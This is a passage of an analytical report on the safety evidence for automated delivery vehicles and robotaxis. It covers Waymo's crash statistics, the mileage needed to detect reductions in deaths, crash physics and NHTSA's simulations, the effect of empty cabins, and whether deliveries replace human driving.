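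Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when the report came out. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. That is over 200 times as many, but only 2.4% of the 11 billion. Waymo is also adding miles much faster than the test fleet Kalra and Paddock imagined. Their 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would cover 22 million miles a year. Waymo's total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Jang, so its cars drove about 100 million miles in the next six months.

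RAND concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and that is still true. Waymo collected most of its miles from a service already open to the public, and a new delivery company starts with none.

The distance also depends heavily on how large the difference is. A standard formula, somewhat more accurate than RAND's for large differences, gives the number of fatal crashes that human drivers would have to be expected to have over the same distance:

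((1.645 + 0.842 × √rate ratio) ÷ (1 − rate ratio))²

The two constants set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. The result is 144 crashes for a rate ratio of 0.8, 20 for 0.5, and about 6 for 0.2. At 2.2 crashes per 100 million miles, these correspond to 6.5 billion, 910 million and 290 million miles. Waymo is therefore close to the distance at which an 80% reduction in fatal crashes would usually be detected, but far from the distance needed to detect a 20% reduction.

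More data on human driving would barely shorten these distances, because the small number of crashes in the automated fleet limits the comparison. Waymo tested this by holding the automated fleet's record fixed at 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles and varying the human mileage. Beyond about 100 million human miles, the confidence interval hardly changed.

The human rate also changes, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock point out that treating it as uncertain would require still more miles.

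### Fatal crashes involving driverless vehicles

At least three fatal crashes have involved a car with no human driver, all of them Waymo's. The table also includes the 2018 death that people often call the first "driverless" one, although a safety driver was aboard.

| Crash | Who struck whom | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona, March 2018 | An Uber test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road | Yes |
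| San Francisco, January 2025 | A speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another of them | No |
| Tempe, September 2025 | A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider | No |
| Dallas, August 2026 | A car struck a pedestrian, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane | No |

The Uber crash was the only one in which the automated vehicle drove into the person who died. Its software classed the woman first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. According to Brookings, the car's automatic braking was switched off, and the safety driver, who was allegedly watching a television show, braked too late. The death belongs in the record of supervised testing because the car had a safety driver.

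Even who struck whom can depend on a report's wording. The headline of CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) follows the police account of the Dallas crash, but the outlet's video describes the man as struck by both vehicles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, with two of its three known fatal crashes occurring in that distance. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 6 fatal crashes over the same distance. This benchmark is rough because Waymo now drives in more places and the national death rate has dropped. The table shows how the comparison changes under different counting rules. It assumes that Waymo's car caused neither crash, as the accounts of both suggest, and, for illustration, that human drivers cause half of the fatal crashes they are in.

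| What counts | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fatal crash the vehicle is in | 2 | 6 | 6% |
| Only fatal crashes its driver causes | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Caused crashes for Waymo, all crashes for people | 0 | 6 | 0.2% |

The first two rows are fair comparisons with nearly the same result. Waymo's cars probably have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers do, but the evidence is borderline. The last row looks decisive only because it uses a different rule for each side. Comparing Nuro's at-fault record with the ordinary human rate would have the same flaw.

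### A fleet of 500 vans

Suppose a retailer runs 500 automated vans, each driving 60 miles a day for 300 days a year, or 9 million miles a year in total. The next table applies the formula to four outcomes. The human rate for fatal crashes comes from the IIHS, and the other three human rates are Waymo's benchmarks for the streets where its cars drive.

| Outcome | Human crashes expected per year | Time to show an 80% reduction | Time to show a 50% reduction | Time to show a 20% reduction |
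|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | 0.2 | 32 years | 100 years | 725 years |
| Serious injury or death | 1.9 | 3.4 years | 11 years | 76 years |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 14 | 5 months | 17 months | 10 years |
| Any injury | 34 | 2 months | 7 months | 4 years |

The retailer's vans would wear out before it could learn from their record whether they kill fewer people. It could find out within about a year and a half whether they had halved the number of crashes that set off an airbag. These times are for dense city streets, where people crash often, and would be longer in the suburbs. The human rate of serious crashes in Phoenix is about a quarter of San Francisco's.

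Two hundred driverless trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would cover 20 million miles a year. To show a death rate below the large-truck rate of 1.6 per 100 million miles, they would need more than nine years without a death. They would need longer on interstates, where fewer people die per mile. For passenger vehicles on urban freeways, Scanlon and colleagues estimate that confirming a 75% reduction in fatal crashes would take 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles, and confirming a 25% reduction would take 8.4 to 21.4 billion.

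Neolix may be the exception. It claims 160 million miles, which would be enough for a useful first comparison of deaths if its crash data and a death rate for local human drivers were available.

### Serious injuries, airbags and injury-risk models

Because deaths are so rare, researchers compare other outcomes instead. The closest substitute is a crash that causes serious injury or death, which is about ten times as common as a fatal crash. Researchers include the deaths because otherwise a system that killed people instead of injuring them would look safer.

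This measure also depends on the counting rule. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reports that in June 2026, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. A month later in Los Angeles, a car seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo's method counts the worst injury to anyone in the sequence, so the Los Angeles crash can count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo even though its car never touched the pedestrian. The human benchmark uses the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but the count doesn't reliably show how often the system makes mistakes.

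Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. By Waymo's definition, the 3 should include the San Francisco and Tempe deaths. If they do, fatal crashes fell by only two-thirds, from about 6 to 2. The difference between the two reductions may be chance because the numbers are so small, but it is still a good reason not to quote the 95% as a reduction in deaths.

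Airbag deployments are more common and easier to verify, because an airbag either fires or doesn't. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, while those that set off one in Waymo's own car fell by 95%. The broader measure is better for delivery, where the main concern is people outside the vehicle. But it still misses many crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting a person often doesn't set off an airbag. A van fleet could therefore have far fewer airbag crashes without killing fewer pedestrians.

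Injury-risk models use every crash, including minor ones. Engineers estimate the impact speed or the change in speed, look up the probability of death for that kind of impact, and add up the probabilities. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 bumps with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each, 50 moderate crashes with a risk of 1 in 1,000, and 2 severe ones with a risk of 1 in 10:

0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 expected deaths

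The two severe crashes account for over three-quarters of the total, and a third severe crash would raise it to 0.36. The model uses more information from each crash than a simple count does, but the result still depends on a few rare events.

Researchers can also simulate how a system would have handled crashes that killed people. In a study of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo reports that its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second figure is more informative, because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights will avoid starting many of these conflicts. Waymo ran the simulations itself, and neither figure covers deaths that an automated system might cause in situations where people seldom crash.

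### When fewer minor crashes mean fewer deaths

Minor and fatal crashes are often of different types. On the urban freeways that Scanlon and colleagues studied, rear-end crashes and crashes between vehicles side by side made up at least two-thirds of all police-reported crashes but a much smaller share of fatal ones.

| Type of freeway crash | Share of police-reported crashes | Share of fatal crashes |
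|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 45–53% | 9–23% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 20–35% | 8–21% |
| Single vehicle | 6–12% | 21–26% |
| Pedestrian | 1% or less | 9–21% |

Suppose a driverless truck halved the first two types of crash and changed nothing else. At the midpoint of each range, its total crashes would fall by about 38% but its fatal crashes by only about 15%. If it also had trouble recognising pedestrians, deaths could rise even as total crashes fell. A cautious vehicle might instead have more low-speed rear-end crashes but fewer fatal ones.

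A fall in minor crashes is better evidence about deaths if it appears in every type of crash that kills people and is at least as large among more severe crashes. Waymo's record on city streets mostly meets both conditions, with large reductions in injury crashes at intersections and with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The main gap is head-on crashes, where Waymo's cars had 9 that set off an airbag and human drivers would have had about 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Head-on crashes are often deadly, and there is a limit to what a car can do about an oncoming driver who crosses the centre line. Delivery vehicles on fast two-lane roads would face that risk more often than city taxis do.

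### Software updates

The Poisson calculations assume a steady rate, but a software update can change a fleet's rate overnight. Jang's insurance model also allows for a version that does worse in one city than in another, as a system developed mainly on Phoenix's streets might in San Francisco.

Waymo pools all its driverless miles because dividing them by software version would leave too few crashes in each group. It points out that recent miles dominate the total and that researchers have long pooled data on several manufacturers' automatic braking systems. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate how many injuries the fleet has prevented so far, but it provides much weaker evidence about a newly installed version.

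At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would drive about 34 million miles in two months. Human drivers would be expected to have 0.7 fatal crashes over that distance. A software version twice as dangerous as human drivers would have a 23% chance of having none, even if it stayed in use for the full two months. Airbag crashes would reveal a problem sooner. Waymo's cars would usually have about 10 in two months, and a version that doubled the rate would have about 20, which would probably stand out. The retailer's 500 vans would drive only 1.5 million miles in the same time. At Waymo's rate, they would be expected to have less than one airbag crash, so the retailer would have to judge each update mainly by simulation and supervised testing.

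## Speed, weight and empty cabins

Two fleets with the same crash rate can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on how fast the vehicles are going when they crash, how heavy and stiff they are, and how many people are inside. Automated delivery can change all of these, so it can reduce injuries even if the software drives no better than a person.

### Energy and speed

A moving vehicle's kinetic energy is:

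energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A small delivery vehicle weighing 1,200 kg has about 75 kJ of kinetic energy at 25 mph (11.2 m/s). A 4,000 kg van at 45 mph (20.1 m/s) has about 810 kJ, nearly 11 times as much. The van is 3.3 times as heavy and 1.8 times as fast, but kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so weight and speed contribute about equally to the difference.

Energy alone doesn't tell us who gets hurt. If two bodies move off together after an impact, the struck one changes speed by:

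impact speed × striking mass ÷ (striking mass + struck mass)

A parked car weighing 1,600 kg would be pushed to 11 mph if the small vehicle hit it at 25 mph, to 18 mph if the van hit it at that speed, and to 32 mph if the van hit it at 45 mph. The vehicle's weight hardly matters for a 75 kg pedestrian, because the small vehicle would bring the pedestrian to 94% of its own speed and the van to 98%. Reducing vehicle weight therefore mainly protects people in other cars, and protecting pedestrians requires lower speeds and better-shaped fronts.

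A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with impact speed. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) cites crash records from 1999 to 2007 in which the risk at 50 km/h was more than twice that at 40 km/h and more than five times that at 30 km/h. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander's well-known curve for adults hit by the fronts of cars in Germany, published in 2009, has the same shape:

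risk of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09 × speed in km/h))

American vehicles have grown taller since then. Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 recent pedestrian crashes to estimate risk by speed and front-end height. The table compares their figures for serious injury, as reported in PropertyCasualty360's *Walkers beware* (2025), with the German curve for death. The American figures at 25 mph are interpolated using a logistic curve through the figures at the other two speeds.

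| Impact speed | Death, German cars | Serious injury, median US car | Serious injury, median US pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 0.9% | 9% | 11% |
| 25 mph | 4% | About 25% | About 53% |
| 35 mph | 14% | 52% | 91% |

At 15 mph the pickup is barely more dangerous than the car, but at 35 mph it is nearly twice as dangerous. Slowing down therefore reduces the risk from a tall delivery van more than the risk from a car. PropertyCasualty360 also cites an earlier IIHS finding that pickups, SUVs and vans with hoods over 40 inches high were 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit, and another that drivers of larger vehicles were more likely to hit pedestrians while turning. Cameras on the outside of an automated van may help prevent crashes while turning, but they don't reduce the danger from a high hood.

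Small differences in travelling speed can become large differences in impact speed. Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a van, the driver takes one second to react, and the van then brakes at 7 m/s². A van travelling at 30 mph would reach the child at 21 mph, while one travelling at 25 mph would have slowed to 3 mph. With a system that reacted in half a second, the van would stop in time even from 30 mph. An automated van could thus prevent the injury by reacting faster or simply by driving more slowly, but a retailer could already slow its human-driven vans by limiting them to 25 mph.

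The automated crash records also show the effect of speed. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 14% of the incidents in which the automated vehicle was stationary. The share was 43% when the vehicle was travelling at 11 to 44 mph and 55% at 45 mph or more, although the fastest group included only 11 incidents.

### Slow vehicles on fast roads

A low top speed is safest where other traffic is also slow. Nuro's R2, which NHTSA exempted from its mirror and windshield rules, belongs to a US class of low-speed vehicles that can go no faster than 25 mph. A car driving at the speed limit closes on an R2 at top speed by 10 mph on a 35 mph street and by 20 mph on a 45 mph road, where the driver behind has half as long to notice it.

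If a 1,600 kg car runs into the back of a 1,200 kg delivery vehicle travelling at 25 mph, the car loses about 4 mph on the first road and 9 mph on the second. On a motorway at 65 mph, it would lose 17 mph. The delivery vehicle has nobody aboard, so everyone who could be hurt is in the car. Some drivers will also overtake the delivery vehicle, which on a two-lane road can cause a head-on crash between two other vehicles. If the delivery vehicle touches neither of them, the crash may never appear in its record.

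Good results at low speed don't carry over to motorways. Suppose a driving system occasionally stops in its lane for no reason. On a 25 mph street, a car that fails to brake and hits the stationary 1,200 kg vehicle loses 11 mph, and the car's driver may have a sore neck. In the same collision on a motorway, the car loses 28 mph. If the stationary vehicle is a loaded tractor-trailer, the car loses over 60 mph, which is much the same as hitting a wall. A company could therefore record many minor rear-end collisions on city streets from a fault that would kill people on a motorway.

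The driving system also has less time to react at higher speeds. A sensor that detects an obstacle 100 metres away gives almost nine seconds' warning at 25 mph and under three and a half at 65 mph. With hard braking, a car takes about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 60 metres from 65 mph, and a truck needs much more. The IIHS study did not test this because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use freeways.

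### NHTSA's simulated crashes

Ordinary cars need a strong cabin and a front end that shields it, to protect the people inside. A vehicle without occupants needs neither, so its designers could make the whole front soft enough to cushion whatever it hits, or they could build a stiff box to protect the cargo.

NHTSA commissioned a study of how much this choice matters. In *Crash Compatibility for Occupantless Delivery Vehicles*, Kan, Reichert and Park (2024) ran more than 120 computer simultations of occupantless vehicles hitting a 2015 Toyota Camry sedan or a 2020 Nissan Rogue SUV that had a virtual crash dummy in the driver's seat. The simulations use finite element models, which divide each vehicle into many small pieces and calculate how each piece bends and pushes on its neighbours.

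The George Mason University researchers first looked for real crashes to copy. California had 144 reports of automated-vehicle crashes from 2014 to 2019, but most of the well-documented ones were rear-end bumps at under 5 mph. The researchers therefore turned to more than 9,000 crashes of conventional cars and chose three types: a full head-on crash, a head-on crash at a slight angle with half the fronts overlapping, and a 90-degree impact into the side of a stationary car.

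Three measures describe how a vehicle treats the one it hits:

- Bumper height. US rules for cars set a zone 16 to 20 inches above the ground, so that the strong parts of two vehicles meet and one does not ride over the other.
- The occupant load criterion. The vehicle meets a 1,400 kg trolley with a crushable face, both travelling at 50 km/h. The criterion is the deceleration, in g, that a belted person on the trolley would feel. The European safety programme Euro NCAP gives full marks below 25 g and none above 40 g, and it deducts points if the vehicle punches too deep into the crushable face.
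- Crush work stiffness, which is how hard the front pushes back over its first 400 mm of crumpling. A vehicle with a high value leaves more of the crumpling to the other car.

Real-world evidence supports designing to such rules. Kan and colleagues cite a 2009 report by insurers and carmakers that linked vehicles built to voluntary compatibility standards with 19% fewer deaths among car drivers.

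The team modelled four classes of delivery vehicle, each in three versions that differed in stiffness or weight. The table gives the resulting scores on the head injury criterion, calculated from how sharply and for how long the dummy's head accelerates. The team classed scores below 500 as low and above 700 as high. In the head-on crashes, both vehicles travel at the speed shown. The comparison column comes from driving the Camry into a rigid wall, which is equivalent to hitting an identical Camry head-on.

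| Class and model for it | Mass | Speed | Head-on with Camry | Camry with identical car | Side of Camry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (Nuro) | 804 kg | 35 km/h | 33–84 | 162 | 4–5 |
| Mid-size (Mercedes Vision Urbanetic) | 1,467 kg | 40 km/h | 91–182 | 189 | 36–74 |
| Large (Einride pod) | 4,000 kg | 45 km/h | 147–161 | 198 | 387–1,091 |
| Tractor (Volvo Vera) | 3,400 kg | 50 km/h | 116–400 | 289 | 571–1,070 |

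In a head-on crash, a sedan driver would fare better against the small delivery vehicle than against another sedan. With the tractor, the outcome depends on the design. The stiffest version gave the Camry's driver a score of 400 and the Rogue's driver 961. In an angled crash, it pushed the Rogue's footwell in by 298 mm, compared with 77 mm for the most forgiving version.

The stiffness of a vehicle's front can matter more than its weight. Giving the mid-size vehicle a stiffer front, with almost no change in mass, raised its head-on score from 91 to 146. Adding 800 kg of cargo to the stiffer vehicle raised the score by less, to 182. A manufacturer could remove much of the danger with a softer front, without reducing payload.

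Raising the small vehicle's speed from 35 to 50 km/h doubled both its energy and the dent it left in the Camry's door at chest height, which grew from 108 to 212 mm. Injury severity can rise faster than energy. In a reference test with standard side-impact barriers, going from a 1,500 kg barrier at 50 km/h to a 1,900 kg one at 60 km/h increased the energy by about 80% and the head injury score from 239 to 1,789.

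Softening the large vehicle's lower front improved its compatibility score, from 36 g in the stiffest version to 28 g, and reduced the damage to the Camry's door. But in the side impact, the soft lower front crumpled and let the tall, stiff upper front push into the roof and upper door pillar, next to the driver's head. The head injury score was 1,091, compared with 387 with the stiff lower front. In the Rogue, the scores were 658 and 166, and the roof caved in by 308 mm instead of 39 mm.

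A regulator relying on the usual frontal test would have preferred the version that was worse for the driver's head. Softening or sloping the upper front as well would probably fix this, but the study didn't test it. The problem matters for delivery because a tall box is the obvious shape for carrying parcels.

The crash performance of vans now on the road is fairly easy to improve on. Kan and colleagues cite a Euro NCAP test in which a conventional commercial van scored 34 g and pushed too far into the barrier. The basic versions of all four simulated vehicles did better, at 16 to 32 g. An automated vehicle could therefore make crashes milder just by having a better front than the van it replaces, but a van with a driver could have a better front too.

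These simulations are of little use for judging driverless heavy trucks. The "tractor" weighs less than a tenth as much as a loaded tractor-trailer, and its speed of 50 km/h is far below highway speed. The team built it from a model of a Chevrolet pickup and the two smaller vehicles from a model of a Toyota Yaris, so real designs may crumple differently. The delivery vehicle always struck with its front, so the study didn't cover a car hitting a stationary or slow delivery vehicle from behind. It also didn't include pedestrians or cyclists, although the summary of a related project, *Crashworthiness Compatibility Investigation of Autonomous Vehicles with Current Passenger Vehicles*, mentions vulnerable road users among the people designers need to consider.

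### Empty cars in the IIHS sample

A crash can hurt fewer people when a vehicle is empty. In the IIHS study, 64 Waymo cars were in driverless crashes that a person might have reported, and 31 of those cars had nobody inside.

| Waymo car | Crashes | Damage only | Injury, or injury unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 31 | 25 (81%) | 6 (19%) |
| Occupied | 33 | 18 (55%) | 15 (45%) |

The same software was driving in both rows. If the crashes of the empty cars had hurt someone as often as those of the occupied ones, the top right-hand cell would have been about 14 instead of 6, and the total 29 instead of 21. Human drivers would have had about 85 such crashes over the same distance, if we count their unknown cases in the same way. The rate ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.34, almost the same as the 0.32 for crashes of all kinds.

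On this rough test, the empty seats explain why Waymo did better on injuries than on crashes, and the driving explains the rest of its advantage. The counts are small, so chance could account for part of the gap between the two rows. The adjustment for empty seats is also too large if empty cars have milder crashes because they use quieter streets.

Teoh and colleagues call the effect a statistical bias but accept that it may be a real benefit to the population, because fewer people are exposed to injury. They add that extra robotaxi traffic could shrink or reverse that benefit. Both descriptions are right, because the effect can distort a measure of how well the software drives and still reduce the number of people who go to hospital.

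In a delivery fleet that always runs empty, the benefit can also hide worse driving. People inside the truck were 17.2% of those killed in US large-truck crashes in 2024. With empty cabs, trucks could therefore be in about 21% more fatal crashes before total deaths rose:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.172) ≈ 1.21

For light vans the margin may be much wider. In the IIHS van study, the only people killed were in the van in 44% of the fatal crashes that safety systems might have addressed. If that share held for all fatal van crashes, empty automated vans could have nearly 80% more crashes of the kind that now kill people before the number of fatal crashes rose, though everyone killed would then be outside the van.

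### Virginia Tech's 58%

Witcher, Henry and colleagues (2021) estimated how real crashes would have turned out if occupantless vehicles had been involved. Their Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study, *Estimating Crash Consequences for Occupantless Automated Vehicles*, drew the crashes from US national databases and from the naturalistic driving study that Goodall also used. The method is counterfactual simulation, which changes one feature of past events and recalculates the outcome.

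The estimated benefit comes from three changes, none of which depends on the software driving better than a person. The vehicles are smaller, so they would avoid some crashes by missing things that a wider vehicle would clip. Other crashes would be less severe because the vehicles are built to be gentler on impact. And nobody would be inside the vehicle to be hurt.

| | Deaths | People injured |
|---|---|---|
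| In the databases | 58,852 | 6,615,117 |
| Avoided with full adoption | 34,284 (58.2%) | 4,088,935 (61.8%) |
| Share of that from having nobody aboard | 83% | 72.1% |
| Reduction without that share | About 10% | About 17% |

The bottom row follows from the others. Of the 34,284 deaths avoided, about 28,500 disappear because the model empties the seats. Size and crash design account for the remaining 5,800, or 10% of the deaths in the databases. (The 58,852 deaths are more than the United States has in a year, so 34,284 is not an annual saving.)

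Most of the 58% therefore depends on the assumption that the people who died in those seats would otherwise have been somewhere safe. That is plausible for someone who was driving to buy milk, because a delivery vehicle could bring the milk while they stayed at home. It isn't plausible for someone driving to work or to visit a parent, because a delivery vehicle can't replace that trip. Couriers fall somewhere in between, because the delivery no longer puts them at risk, but they still need a job, and the next one may also involve driving.

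The premise matches Nuro's business plan. In its *2021 ESG Report* (2022), Nuro says it wants to replace the trips people make to run errands, and that its design "decreases the number of vehicle occupants at risk". The university's archive lists no sponsor for the Virginia Tech study, but the file is called "Final_Report_Nuro_Release". Nuro therefore probably had some part in the study and may have paid for it, and it would certainly gain from the result.

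The estimated reduction in deaths depends heavily on how much travel deliveries could replace. If they could replace only a fifth of the travel in the model, and those trips are as risky as the rest, the reduction falls from 58% to about 12%. Nearly 10 of those 12 points come from people staying at home. If half of those people use the time they save to drive somewhere else, at the same risk, the reduction falls to about 7%. Both fractions are invented, but any realistic figures would lower the estimate considerably.

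Witcher and colleagues warn that their results are not definitive estimates of the benefit and that some of their assumptions may not come true soon, so quoting the 58% as a forecast goes further than they do. They offer the study as an aid to thinking about what such vehicles could do. It is useful for that because it shows that who is in a vehicle can matter more than how it is built.

### Occupants and everyone else

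Police records usually show which vehicle each injured person was in, so a researcher can split the human baseline the same way as the automated record. The choice of figure depends on the decision it will inform.

A transport authority that wants fewer people hurt in its city should count everyone, including the drivers who are no longer in the vans. If an automated fleet replaces human drivers, their injuries on the job stop. The authority should count this reduction only for trips that a person would otherwise have driven, because the other trips had no driver to protect.

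An engineer or regulator judging how well the system drives should count only harm to people outside the vehicle, for both the automated fleet and the human drivers. A council deciding whether to allow vans on a residential street should do the same, because an empty driver's seat doesn't protect the residents a van might hit. Another good measure is the number of crashes above a set severity, such as those that change the other vehicle's speed by more than 20 mph, because it doesn't depend on how many people were aboard.

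A separate figure for harm to occupants is useful mainly to those who choose to ride in the vehicle or require someone else to. A passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs it, and so does a haulage company that keeps an observer in the cab.

For large trucks, the choice changes the benchmark. Crashes involving them killed 5,340 people in 2024, or about 1.6 per 100 million truck miles. Without the 920 who were in the trucks, the rate is:

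4,420 ÷ 3,300 hundred-millions of miles ≈ 1.3

If a driverless fleet had 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, all of them outside its empty cabs, it would be slightly safer than human truckers by the first figure, but by the second it would kill other road users at a rate about 12% higher.

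## Do automated deliveries replace human driving or add to it?

Safer driving doesn't always reduce injuries, because people and companies may also drive more. Litman and Fitzroy (2024) point out in *Safe Travels* that the US death rate per mile has fallen by more than two-thirds in half a century, but that extra driving often offsets such gains when researchers count casualties per person. Automated delivery could have the same problem if it is both safer and cheaper, since retailers would use more of it.

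### The break-even condition

Suppose automated vehicles drive M miles and do an amount of harm a per mile, while human drivers do an amount h. The displacement ratio, d, is the number of human-driven miles that disappear for each automated mile. The automated vehicles add M × a to the harm on the road, and the missing human miles take away M × d × h:

change in harm = M(a − d·h)

Harm falls only if the number of human miles that each automated mile removes (d) is greater than the ratio of the automated rate to the human rate (a ÷ h). The insurers' researchers measured a ratio of 0.32 for Waymo's cars, and at that ratio each automated mile must remove more than 0.32 human miles. An automated van that crashes at 0.8 times the human rate must remove more than 0.8 human miles for each mile it drives.

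The ratio of human driving removed to automated driving added is 1 when an automated van replaces a human-driven van on the same route. It is 0 for deliveries that nobody would otherwise have driven, so all of their risk is additional. It can be well above 1 if one delivery round replaces many separate car trips. It can also be negative if home delivery leads people to drive more, in which case harm would rise even if the automated vehicles never crashed.

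The human rate has to describe the miles that disappear, which depends on the choice of baseline. A fleet that replaces some van miles and some car miles needs a separate ratio and rate for each:

change in harm = M(a − d₁h₁ − d₂h₂)

### A parcel example

The mileages here are invented. Vans drive 500 miles to deliver 1,000 parcels. Small automated vehicles carry fewer parcels and return to the depot more often, so they drive 2,000 miles. Each automated mile therefore removes only 0.25 human miles. At 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for the automated vehicles, the rates behind the 0.32, a million parcels lead to:

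vans: 0.5 million miles × 4.06 = 2.03 crashes

small vehicles: 2 million miles × 1.28 = 2.56 crashes

Crashes rise by about 26%, even though the automated vehicles have 68% fewer of them per mile.

Now suppose the same small vehicles bring goods that people would otherwise have gone out to buy. If one parcel in four saves a car trip, and each of those trips would have added 4 miles of driving, customers drive 1,000 fewer miles for every 1,000 parcels. The displacement ratio is 0.5. For every million parcels, the avoided car trips prevent 4.06 crashes and the deliveries add 2.56, so crashes fall by 37%.

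Either result could reverse if the crashes differ in severity. To allow for this, multiply each crash rate by the average harm per crash. The condition becomes:

d > (a ÷ h) × (harm per automated crash ÷ harm per human crash)

Replacing vans with the small vehicles leads to more crashes, but total harm still falls if their average crash does less than 79% as much harm as a van's. That seems likely for a light, slow vehicle with nobody aboard. Replacing shopping trips leads to fewer crashes, so total harm rises only if the delivery vehicle's average crash does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a car's. A small vehicle's crashes probably wouldn't do that much harm, but those of a heavy automated van with a tall, stiff front might.

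### Small vehicles against full vans

In the invented example, the small vehicles drive four times as far as the vans. Jennings and Figliozzi, of Portland State University, calculated smaller increases, up to about 3.4 times the van's mileage. They compared a conventional van with Udelv's automated one, which has 32 compartments and a range of 60 miles, and estimated the distance with a standard approximation for delivery rounds, which comes to:

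total miles = 2 × distance to depot × number of vehicles + 0.7 × √(area × customers)

The first term is the driving to and from the depot, and the second is the driving between customers. In the default case, 118 customers live in an area of 100 square miles, 10 miles from the depot. One van drives 20 miles to and from the depot and 76 miles between customers, 96 in all. The same job takes four Udelv vehicles because each has a limited number of compartments. Together they drive the same 76 miles between customers but 80 miles to and from the depot, 156 in all.

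The table converts their miles per customer into displacement ratios and applies two rate ratios, the 0.32 and a less impressive 0.8.

| Case | Van, miles per customer | Udelv, miles per customer | Displacement ratio | Change in crashes at 0.32 | Change in crashes at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot inside the delivery area | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 | −68% | −20% |
| Default | 0.81 | 1.32 | 0.61 | −48% | +30% |
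| Dense area (10 square miles) | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.33 | −3% | +143% |
| Depot 24 miles away | 1.13 | 3.82 | 0.30 | +8% | +170% |

In a dense area, a fleet with Waymo's crash rate would barely reduce crashes, and a fleet that was 20% safer per mile than human drivers would more than double them. Replacing each van mile takes more automated miles in a dense area because a van can serve more customers per shift there, so it takes more small vehicles to replace it, each making its own trip to the depot.

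In the model's dense case, Udelv's vehicles drive three times as far per customer as the van, but a delivery costs $2.27 instead of $2.45 because the researchers assumed that an automated vehicle costs $30 an hour and a van with a driver $40. The company pays for its own vehicle hours but not for most of the risk to other people, so the cheapest fleet can increase harm.

The extra miles come from the size of the vehicle rather than from automation. An automated van with room for 200 parcels would drive no farther than a human-driven one on the same round, and it might drive less because it isn't limited to a driver's shift. By the same formula, 200 customers in the default area need two human-driven vans, since one driver can't serve them all in ten hours, and together the vans drive 139 miles. A single automated van could do the round in 119 miles and about 15 hours, a displacement ratio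 of 1.17, if customers accepted deliveries late in the evening.

### Deliveries and shopping trips

Companies such as Nuro hope their deliveries will replace customers' driving more than couriers' driving. Spurlock, Todd-Blick and colleagues (2020), in *Children, Income, and the Impact of Home Delivery on Household Shopping Trips*, tried to measure how often delivery does so. They surveyed households in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018, asking how many deliveries and shopping trips each household had in a typical week, and how many extra trips it would have made if those deliveries had not been available.

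On average, deliveries replaced 12% of shopping trips by car, while for 9% of purchases they supplemented trips. Subtracting one figure from the other does not give a net effect, because the first is a share of trips and the second a share of purchases. The share of deliveries that replaced a car trip is probably much higher than 12%, because in 55–70% of households every delivery replaced a trip of some kind. In another 20–35%, every delivery was an addition. Meals were more likely to be additions in households with children or high incomes, which is a disadvantage for restaurant delivery because a meal usually travels in a small order.

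Only 1,045 people responded out of 60,000 addresses, and 83% of the respondents had a degree, compared with 45% of the area's population. Each received a $10 Amazon gift card, which may have attracted people who already shopped online. To answer the question about extra trips, respondents also had to predict what they would do, and they may not have known.

Shasha Cao and colleagues at Arizona State University used purchase records from more than 90,000 US households from 2016 to 2019 to study over 1,500 that began to have groceries delivered regularly. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Grocery Deliveries Help People Go Out and Shop More* (2024), these households bought most of their groceries online but made almost 9% more grocery shopping trips in person. They were also about 30% more likely than other households to try new shops. Cao thinks people used the time they saved to go out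 for less essential things.

If that is right, the displacement ratio for those households could be negative. But the records show trips rather than miles, and the extra trips may have been short or on the way to somewhere else. Families may also start using delivery after a life change such as the birth of a child, which could itself increase shopping of every kind.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A person can correctly report that a delivery saved a drive to the supermarket, then use the free hour to drive to a garden centre. Answers to the Berkeley question would include the avoided trip but probably not the added one.

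### Why the estimates differ so much

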